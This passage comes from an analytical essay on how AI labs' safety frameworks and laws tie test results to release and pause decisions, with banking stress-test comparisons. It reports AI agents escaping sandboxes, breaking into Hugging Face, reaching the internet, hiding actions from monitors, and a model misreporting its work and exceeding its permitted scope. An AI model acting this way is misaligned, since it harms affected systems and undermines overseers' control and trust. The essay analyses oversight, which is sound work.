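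The chief executive or a designated person makes the final decision, with powers that include "accepting any residual risks". The panel gives advice and can't block a release by withholding it. A board committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which makes it harder to waive a requirement quietly. Even so, the executive who wants the release can grant the exception, which is the weakness of default rules described earlier.

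Amendments follow the same route, with the panel recommending and the leadership deciding, and OpenAI does not promise notice of them. After its AI agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then it had dissolved the preparedness team responsible for the document, a step it called streamlining, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported. In the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. But on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated its model Astra Critical in cybersecurity under the existing text. The 2025 version still appeared to be the latest at the start of December.

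OpenAI's practice has changed faster than its framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework to codify this. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one safety review before moving from sandboxed research to employee use and another before release to customers. These reviews cover decisions that the 2025 thresholds mostly don't. But reviewers ask whether the combined protections are "sufficient", and OpenAI writes that its advisory panel and board committee "may" look at the reviewers' conclusions.

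OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, exists to meet legal duties in California and the EU. Its threshold for harm is far lower than the older document's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also covers manipulation of the public and loss of control over a model, though OpenAI calls much of its work on both exploratory. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, "the model is not deployed" unless OpenAI adds measures that reduce it enough. OpenAI's promise to halt development appears only in the older document.

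### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the early versions, a model that reached a capability threshold needed a higher "AI Safety Level", a set of security and misuse protections loosely modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training or deployment when necessary to meet this requirement.

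Version 3.0, from February 2026, withdrew that promise in its old form. Anthropic (2026) describes the version as a comprehensive rewrite that adds two kinds of document. Frontier Safety Roadmaps set out detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports quantify the risk from all the company's deployed models. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause development even where the policy doesn't require it. The company said this had always been true, and any company has the same freedom without a policy.

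Version 3.1 also clarified a threshold for AI research ability. The earlier wording described AI that could compress two years of progress into one, which could mean either that AI systems improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic explained that it meant the first. The difference could decide whether a model meets the threshold, because if a shortage of computing power holds back research, researchers could double their output without doubling the pace of progress.

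Anthropic has had trouble with tests that can only rule a capability out. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, the previous model. That trigger is easier to apply, since comparing two models takes less argument than deciding whether one of them can do a researcher's job. But it leads only to a report, whereas OpenAI sometimes treats a model as over a threshold when it can't show otherwise, and then applies safeguards.

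Since version 3.2, the policy has also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. This goes further than OpenAI's panel, because management doesn't choose the reviewers on its own. However, reviewing a report still falls short of being able to veto a release.

Anthropic changes its policy often. The first four versions appeared over twenty months, and the next four took effect within 91 days in 2026. Many of the changes were small, and the one that strengthened the Trust made oversight tighter, so the pace alone doesn't prove that the rules are getting weaker. An older episode is more revealing. In 2024 Anthropic checked its own compliance and published four lapses:

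- It had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.
- Tests in one area had not been designed to provide the promised safety margin for a sixfold scaling-up.

Few companies publish such a list, and Anthropic judged that none of the lapses had created more than minimal risk. Its remedies are less reassuring, because in three of the four cases it changed the rule. It extended the deadline in the first case to six months to avoid rushed work, removed the ambiguity in the second, and, for the fourth, noted in the new policy that its methods couldn't yet produce confident predictions. Each change may have been right, but a company that writes its own rules will often conclude, after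 breaking one, that the rule was at fault.

### Google DeepMind and the five parts compared

In 2024 Google DeepMind's framework was looser than the other two. It listed "critical capability levels" and a range of safeguards, but Karnofsky noted that it left the company to match safeguards to levels case by case. If a model reached a warning score before the safeguards were ready, Google would put further deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. It could therefore respond to a worrying test result by running another test instead of pausing. The September 2025 revision put more weight on safety cases. Staff review one before an external launch if the model has reached a relevant level. If that level concerns advanced AI research abilities, they also review one before large-scale internal use.

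The table fills in the five parts of a binding link for each company.

| Part | OpenAI, 2025 version | Anthropic, version 3.3 | Google DeepMind, 2024 text and 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Test scores, then a panel's verdict | Risk estimates in reports, and judgements about thresholds | Scores on early-warning tests, then a review of a safety case |
| Trigger | Panel finds High or Critical ability | Thresholds for AI research and for novel chemical or biological weapons, among others | Model reaches a critical capability level, or a warning score short of it |
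| Consequence | High: sufficient safeguards before release. Critical: the same during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified a standard | Mainly reports and safety goals; a pause is largely at the company's discretion | Safeguards and a reviewed safety case; a hold or further protocols if safeguards are late |
| Waiver | Chief executive accepts the remaining risk; board may reverse | Little to waive where the policy leaves the choice open | Company's own reviewers decide what is adequate |
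| Amendment | Leadership, on the panel's advice, with no notice period | Anthropic, with a public log of changes; four versions in 91 days | Google, with no fixed notice period |

Every row of the table depends on people inside the company. The US bank rule also has a waiver, but the bank has to ask the Federal Reserve for it.

### When a rival goes first

AI developers' commitments can weaken when a competitor has weaker safeguards, whereas a bank's capital requirement does not fall because a competitor is short of capital. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than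 the other developer's, with information to support that claim.

The first condition would be easiest to meet if criminals could already download an equally dangerous model, because blocking them at OpenAI would then achieve little. The last would be harder, since OpenAI would need to know how well the rival's safeguards worked. But the three conditions, including the public announcement, apply only to the formal adjustment. The advisory panel also takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient in an ordinary case. It might therefore find the baseline higher and the safeguards good enough without ever invoking the formal adjustment.

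Anthropic's rewritten policy makes a pause depend partly on how far ahead of competitors the company is. Google DeepMind has presented some of its safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, because they do little good if only one developer adopts them. That argument is strong for theft of model weights, since a thief will go to the least secure company, but weaker for a model that would be the first of its kind, because no rival has yet released one that poses the same danger.

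### What outside assessors found

The broadest assessment graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The best framework scored 35 percent, the worst 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The frameworks commonly lacked numerical risk tolerances and clear thresholds for pausing development. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still get only about half the available marks.

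The scores measure published text, so a company gets no credit for unpublished practices and can score well without following its own policy. The criteria also cover much besides binding links between test results and decisions. A company could improve its score by searching more thoroughly for unknown risks without tying any decision to the findings. Still, outsiders can hold a company only to what it has published, and the published texts lack the pause thresholds needed to tie test results to a decision to pause.

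Sam Coggins and co-authors (2025) argue that OpenAI's 2025 framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices". They examined what the text demands, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses, and compared its coverage with a large catalogue of AI risks. They found that OpenAI asks for tests of only a small minority of those risks, and that the framework lets the chief executive deploy models with even more dangerous abilities than it otherwise allows.

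The framework's text supports the second finding. OpenAI writes that High models "must have" sufficient safeguards, but the person who accepts residual risks can decide that this requirement is met, or that it doesn't have to be. So the framework guarantees tests, a report, a recommendation and a decision by a named person, but not sufficient safeguards. The procedure still has some value, because a chief executive who overrules a written warning leaves evidence of it. The paper's criticism of the framework's narrow coverage is less damaging, since a rule for the gravest dangers needn't cover every harm. Coggins and co-authors also object that OpenAI encourages the release of models that fall short of High. Any threshold lets through models just below it, so that objection is about where OpenAI set the threshold.

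METR's comparison, whose December 2025 edition also covered twelve companies, is more descriptive and gives no grades. It treats the conditions for halting deployment separately from those for halting development, which is useful because a company can have a firm rule for deployment and a vague one for development. OpenAI's two documents come close to this, since the legal text includes a deployment clause but not the development halt.

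### California turns promises into duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, gives some of these documents legal force (O'Melveny, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation*, 2025). Large developers must write a framework for catastrophic risks, publish it and comply with it. If they materially change it, they must publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not make materially false statements about their compliance.

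The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The duty to have a framework applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum for one violation is under 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The fine would do little to deter a company that stood to gain much more from an early release, though the court case and the publicity might.

Whether the Act binds a decision depends on what the company has written. If Larkfield published its table, opening Heron to everyone after six successful attacks would be illegal in California. If it published a promise to take "appropriate measures", the state would have to prove that the measures were inappropriate. The company has 30 days after changing a rule to publish the change, so it can act under the new rule before the public has seen it. Larkfield's amendment clause, by contrast, required 90 days' notice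 before a change. The law also makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one, which may lead cautious lawyers to remove the numbers.

An early dispute shows how much the wording of a framework matters. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without following its framework. Before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. In a neighbouring column, which describes the danger, OpenAI mentions such models "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without direction. OpenAI's defence relied on tests of that autonomy, backed by the judgement of internal experts, although the company has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure it.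 Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

Calvin's reading of the text seems stronger. The column that lists the required safeguards has no condition about autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI names a report on misalignment safeguards as its response whenever a model is High in any tracked area. But the neighbouring column gives OpenAI's reading some support, and in court a company would need only a reading that a judge found reasonable.

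Since May 2026, OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the California law. It describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which may go beyond legal requirements. If OpenAI kept training a Critical model without having specified the safeguards, it would break a promise in the Preparedness Framework, but the state would probably now find it harder to treat this as a violation of the law. A state lawyer could respond that OpenAI says the two documents "together describe" its practices.

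The state's most serious action so far relies instead on general laws that long predate AI. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "only one of 80 known incidents". CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and surrender any profits from them.

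OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. If Bonta wins, a court order could dictate how OpenAI tests its models, which a fine under SB 53 could not do. But the order would come well after the event, and would address the conduct in the complaint rather than set a trigger for the next model.

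### New York, Washington and Brussels

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is close to California's law. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law into line with California's. The ban would have restricted release decisions directly, though the meaning of "unreasonable" would have been open to dispute. The final law instead holds developers to the frameworks they publish.

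The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary, with no legal penalty for ignoring it. Still, OpenAI cited it in November as one reason for letting four outside organisations examine its work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models, including some unreleased ones, could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

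The assessors get access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, far more than outsiders usually see. Their findings are advisory. OpenAI expects the reports to be public, so it may have to respond to a bad one, but it has not committed to stopping a training run if METR's findings are bad. If it made that commitment, METR's verdict could affect training the way the outside reviewer's verdict affected Heron's release.

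EU law comes closest to controlling deployment and scaling decisions directly. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whether or not they sign the EU's code of practice. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

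These powers let an authority outside the company intervene in its decision, even after release, though a recall can do little about published weights. But the Act doesn't tie the use of these powers to any test score. Officials would have to open a case, study the evidence and decide what to do, much as European bank supervisors decide what to ask of a bank that has fallen below its guidance.

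## AI releases and pauses in 2025 and 2026: rule or judgement

European officials would need time to build a case against a model, so for now the developers mostly decide whether to act on a bad finding. Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced at least eight decisions that show how they do this. Five began with tests, and the other three came mainly after incidents in which models accessed computer systems without permission.

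### Safeguards as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which are meant for models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Tests had not settled whether the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the company's policy required the safeguards if a model reached the threshold, and also if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it.

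The rule therefore counted an inconclusive result as if the model had met the trigger, the same treatment suggested for Larkfield's crashed networks. Anthropic says it "proactively decided" to take the step and that the policy allowed it. But by its own summary of the rule, its only other choice was to hold the model back until further tests had cleared it.

A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was confused about how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Users would notice no difference, but the distinction matters because Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

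Anthropic could take this precaution without delaying the model because it had started work early. It had judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but began building the safeguards anyway, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). By the time Opus 4 was ready, the company had more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so a thief would need a long time to copy out such large files. The company had also built classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with weapons.

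OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on the web, as High in biology in July 2025. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, the model in the Midas Project's complaint, as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already said in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach" High in that area.

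In both cases OpenAI applied the safeguards for a High model without having found that the model was High, much as Larkfield's head of safety acted before the test was over. This was cautious, but it may also have been the fastest way to release the models, because proving that a model is below a threshold can take months of testing, and a company that has already built the safeguards can release immediately.

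### Astra, rated Critical and released

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability in its upcoming model Astra. It listed stricter controls, including isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them, while compliant work continued.

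OpenAI gave the formal rating on 1 September, after 25 more days of tests. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. Experts also watched Astra use previously unknown flaws to break into a well-protected browser and operating system.

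One of the framework's two definitions of Critical requires working attacks on "many" well-defended critical systems. A browser and an operating system are not obviously many, so OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating, but it chose the stricter one.

The framework's strongest promise, to halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified the safeguards the model needs, never stopped any development. OpenAI listed its new controls on the day it said Critical was possible. On 28 August it restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra, and four days later it rated Astra Critical. The promise may have worked as intended, since OpenAI had the safeguards before it needed them. But OpenAI also chose when to give the rating. If it had rated Astra Critical on 7 August, people could have asked why some training of Astra was continuing.

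OpenAI also judged that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Its evidence included tests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5 percent of those requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. The actual chance should be lower because OpenAI has further defences, including classifiers and stricter treatment of risky accounts. But the framework does not define "sufficient" with a number, so people could disagree about whether 91.5 percent is enough. OpenAI writes "we" throughout and does not name the person who accepted the remaining risk.

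Two days after the rating, OpenAI began releasing Astra but at first limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Everyone else got a version with monitors that stop suspicious activity. OpenAI warned that the monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

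OpenAI also tested whether Astra would break rules without a malicious user. It gave the model very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. On 28 September, however, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain, in which an attacker corrupts code that other people rely on. The attacks were simulated, and the model often seemed to know it. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the institute's Robert Kirk still found the behaviour concerning, because the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

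The two tests measured different things, so both results can be true. The institute's finding arrived 25 days after release began, and under the framework it could affect Astra only if OpenAI chose to act on it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved after tests

On the day the institute published its finding, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, it sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

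The same model had become less likely to give up before finishing a difficult task. Jain described a balance between keeping a model within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A model that treats a missing permission as one more obstacle would do well on persistence but badly on scope.

This is the clearest case of a test result stopping a release, but OpenAI's published framework did not require the company to stop. The framework's thresholds describe dangerous abilities, and none covers how often a model misleads its users. The framework does call for safeguards against a High or Critical model misbehaving, so OpenAI might have reached the same decision through that clause. But Jain spoke of a bar, and the published accounts do not include a figure for it.

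OpenAI could have written a simple rule beforehand, such as not releasing any model that does worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and scope. GPT-6.1 Astra would have failed it. The first Astra would have passed on OpenAI's own tests but might have failed on the British ones, so the result could have depended on which tests the rule used.

The decision ended the release, and OpenAI plans to investigate why the behaviour got worse. Jackson writes that OpenAI will build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. Their release will depend on the same unpublished bar.

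### Pauses after real incidents

After its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. In its newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research, training or products.

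OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in by its own models and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. The framework has a threshold for Critical, but OpenAI had no published rule for pausing training after such a break-in, and it decided the requirements for restarting only after it had stopped.

One result was a new rule on when to pause. Monitors now watch all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". This is close to a binding link of the default kind, because the activity stops if nobody can settle the doubt. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as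 much computing power as running the models it watches.

An incident on 20 September tested the rule. A research model in training got limited internet access through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. The monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If this was the highest class of alert, OpenAI took far longer than 30 minutes. Staff may have stopped the individual agent sooner than the whole run, and the words "expected to" allow some flexibility. Outsiders can check OpenAI's response against the rule only because OpenAI had published a time limit.

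OpenAI then went well beyond the 30-minute rule and paused training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents escaped from sandboxes (sealed-off test environments), moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, which leaves open whether there was a harder route.

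OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. The public evidence for restarting therefore came mainly from OpenAI, though this does not prove that it restarted too early.

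Anthropic's Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests run by outside organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own as well. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic said it needed the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

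By the end of August most of this training had resumed. Some environments stayed off until a person had reviewed them, and others until Anthropic had an improved classifier. No written rule required the pause. Anthropic describes pacing within a company as "a series of decisions that prioritize safety over speed" when the two conflict, which fits judgement better than a rule.

A rule based on pre-release tests would probably not have caught these problems. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic admitted that its audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. OpenAI's existing tests also missed failures in a model built for very long tasks. After seeing these failures, OpenAI paused employees' access to the model and used them to write new tests (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

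### How many followed a rule

The table covers all eight decisions, with OpenAI's two High ratings in one row. The company itself made the decision in every case.

| Decision | What prompted it | Rule written beforehand | What ended it, or could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Tests that could not clear the model | Yes: the higher level applies unless the model is far enough below the threshold | A finding by Anthropic that the model is below the threshold |
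| OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent (July 2025) and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) as High | Precaution, without a finding that either had crossed the threshold | In part: sufficient safeguards for a model found to be High | OpenAI's judgement; it has since strengthened the cyber safeguards |
| OpenAI rates Astra Critical and releases it with limited cyber functions, September 2026 | Tests | Yes: sufficient safeguards during development and before release | OpenAI widens access when it sees fit |
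| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Tests of honesty and scope | None published | A later version that meets OpenAI's bar |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, announced August 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face, plus early test results for Astra | None for a break-in | Security requirements that OpenAI set during the pause |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models, September 2026 | A model's unauthorised internet access | None for so wide a pause | Fixes after OpenAI's own break-out tests |
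| Anthropic pauses cyber tests and riskier training environments, reported August 2026 | Unauthorised access during outside tests | None | New monitoring; some environments await review |

Two of the eight releases and pauses followed a rule written beforehand, though OpenAI itself judged whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient. In two more, OpenAI applied the consequence set out in a written rule before the rule's trigger was met. No published rule required the other four.

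The four decisions that drew on a rule all ended in a release, while the four made without one each stopped something. OpenAI's 7 August pause of work on Astra came closest to being an exception, because the company's framework calls for safeguards while a Critical model is in development. But OpenAI had not yet rated Astra Critical, so that pause was also a precaution.

This pattern partly reflects how the companies wrote their rules. Most of the thresholds set the safeguards a model needs, so they stop a model only when the company hasn't prepared those safeguards in time. Both companies had worked hard to prepare them early.

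### What judgement stopped, and what it restarted

OpenAI used its judgement to go further than its rules required. If it had only followed its published thresholds, it could have judged its safeguards sufficient and released GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Instead it gave up the launch the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. The September pause also uncovered flaws OpenAI had not known about. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign. She sees pacing as companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than as a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

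The restarts also fit Toner's view. Each one followed identifiable work, such as stronger isolation, wider monitoring or repairs, and some of the riskier training stayed paused after the rest had resumed. A fixed delay of 60 days, for example, would have been easier to check, but a company could have let the time pass without making any such changes.

But a company that stops by judgement can also restart by judgement. OpenAI decided what counted as enough time in August and again in September, while it was rewriting the framework that might have limited its choice. The people who make these decisions also change. By mid-August, Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems, had left OpenAI, along with several other senior people who worked on safety or ethics. Their successors may be just as careful, but no published rule requires them to hold back the next model that behaves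 like GPT-6.1 Astra.

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. He argues that unless governments have a way to assess models before release, the public depends on the "good intentions of companies that have every reason to behave recklessly". He expects rivals to be tempted to use any delay to get ahead. His argument would hold even if OpenAI had acted well in all of these cases and every pause had been the right length.

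Anthropic has shown that a company can at least write down when a pause should end. In April 2026 it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. Some rewarded cheating, and others set tasks that a model could not complete. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and required each one to be fixed and pass a new review before it could return to a training run.

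The condition specified an action that someone could check, and it applied to each environment separately, so one bad environment did not delay the rest. But in some cases human reviewers dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms, in effect waiving the condition, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

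Eight decisions are too few to show how often judgement works. They come from two companies, which supplied nearly all the details themselves. Most of the press reports about GPT-6.1 Astra rely on one newspaper's conversation with one OpenAI executive. The sample is also skewed towards caution, because a company has good reason to announce that it held a model back. If staff argued over a bad test result and the company released the model anyway, the public would probably never hear about it.

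## Why scenario findings usually stay advice

AI companies rarely publish the warnings they ignored, so banking offers better evidence. After the 2008 crisis, supervisors examined how banks had used their own stress tests and found that most had done little with them.

### Severe scenarios look implausible

The Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) reports that the scenarios banks called severe before the financial crisis typically produced losses of no more than one quarter's earnings, and usually much less. Even a strict rule for acting on the results would have had no effect, because the losses were too small to trigger it.

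Risk managers at many banks had trouble persuading senior management to accept harsher scenarios. Boards and executives often regarded extreme or unusual scenarios as implausible, and recent history seemed to support that view. Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, compared the British economy between 1998 and 2007 with records going back to 1857 in his speech *Why banks failed the stress test*. Growth had varied more than four times as much over the long run as it did in that decade.

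British regulators required banks to simulate a one-in-25-year stress. In the 25 years up to 2007, the economy shrank by 1.4 percent in its worst year. Over the whole record, the average one-in-25-year fall in output was 3.8 percent. A bank that looked only at recent decades would have prepared for a recession less than half as deep as the longer record suggested. Haldane uses the term disaster myopia for people's tendency to think a disaster less likely the longer ago it happened, until they treat its probability as zero.

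Analysts also softened scenarios before any executive could reject them. A few years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the financial regulator of the time held seminars with banks and asked which stresses they routinely tested. The stresses were very modest. According to Haldane, one banker explained that nobody had an incentive to run a severe test and show it to management. If a shock that severe came, the staff would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway.

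That is one unnamed banker's account, retold by an official who was arguing for tougher tests. The Basel Committee drew on wider evidence, including questionnaires and industry workshops, but it wrote in 2009, when everybody knew which scenario would have been the right one. A board that in 2005 dismissed the scenario of a mortgage market collapse had probably also dismissed other alarming scenarios that never happened.

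The Basel Committee also found exceptions. At banks that were highly exposed to the crisis but came through it comparatively well, senior managers had taken an active interest in the tests and used the results in strategic decisions. Those managers may also have been better at their jobs in other ways, but their banks show that advice can work when the people in charge want it.

One argument for having outsiders write the scenarios is that a harsh scenario doesn't threaten their bonuses. This is better than one reason Haldane gave for having the authorities write them, which was that they ought to be more immune to disaster myopia. Earlier in the same speech, he had said that officials are just as likely to succumb to it.

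### Exploratory from the start

Organisers sometimes rule out consequences before an exercise begins. In 2021 the Bank of England tested seven large banks and building societies, along with large insurers, against three 30-year climate scenarios. In one, governments start cutting emissions immediately. In another, they wait ten years and then act abruptly. In the third, they add nothing to existing policies, and warming reaches 3.3°C.

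The Bank of England's *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021) states that the Bank would not use the exercise to set capital requirements or tie a firm's projected losses directly to actions the firm had to take. The Bank called it a learning exercise because expertise in modelling climate risks was "in its infancy".

The results supported that caution. The Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) projected that climate losses would reduce yearly profits by an average of 10 to 15 percent. But firms' loss estimates for the same corporate customers varied widely. On average, the most conservative estimates were around ten times as high as the least conservative.

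Suppose two banks have each lent £10 billion to the same companies, and one projects losses of 0.5 percent (£50 million) while the other projects 5 percent (£500 million). If a rule had turned those figures into capital requirements, the second bank would have had to hold much more capital because its estimate was cautious, and both would have learned to estimate low.

Five months later the head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, Sam Woods, wrote to the chief executives of banks and insurers about their handling of climate risk. In *Thematic feedback on the PRA's supervision of climate-related financial risk*, Woods (2022) found that firms' scenario analysis was generally not developed well enough to support effective decisions. Only a limited number of firms used it to consider future revenue. In some cases, supervisors couldn't tell whether the results had entered the firm's own assessment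 of its capital needs or influenced its risk appetite.

Woods describes a few firms that did better by linking scenario results to business strategy. He also says that some held capital for climate risks, though he doesn't trace that capital to the Bank's exercise. In December 2025, four and a half years after the exercise was announced, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Enhancing banks’ and insurers’ approaches to managing climate-related risks* required firms to show a strong understanding of how scenario results inform their business decisions. That comes close to making firms answer for how they use the results.

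The Federal Reserve ran a similar pilot in 2023 with six of the largest US banks. Each bank estimated how a severe hurricane in the Northeast would affect its property loans, including a version in which nobody had insurance. Each also projected how its business loans would perform over ten years under two climate policies. The Federal Reserve's *Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024) describes the pilot as exploratory, with no consequences for capital or supervision. The Federal Reserve wanted to learn how banks manage climate risks and to help banks and supervisors measure them better.

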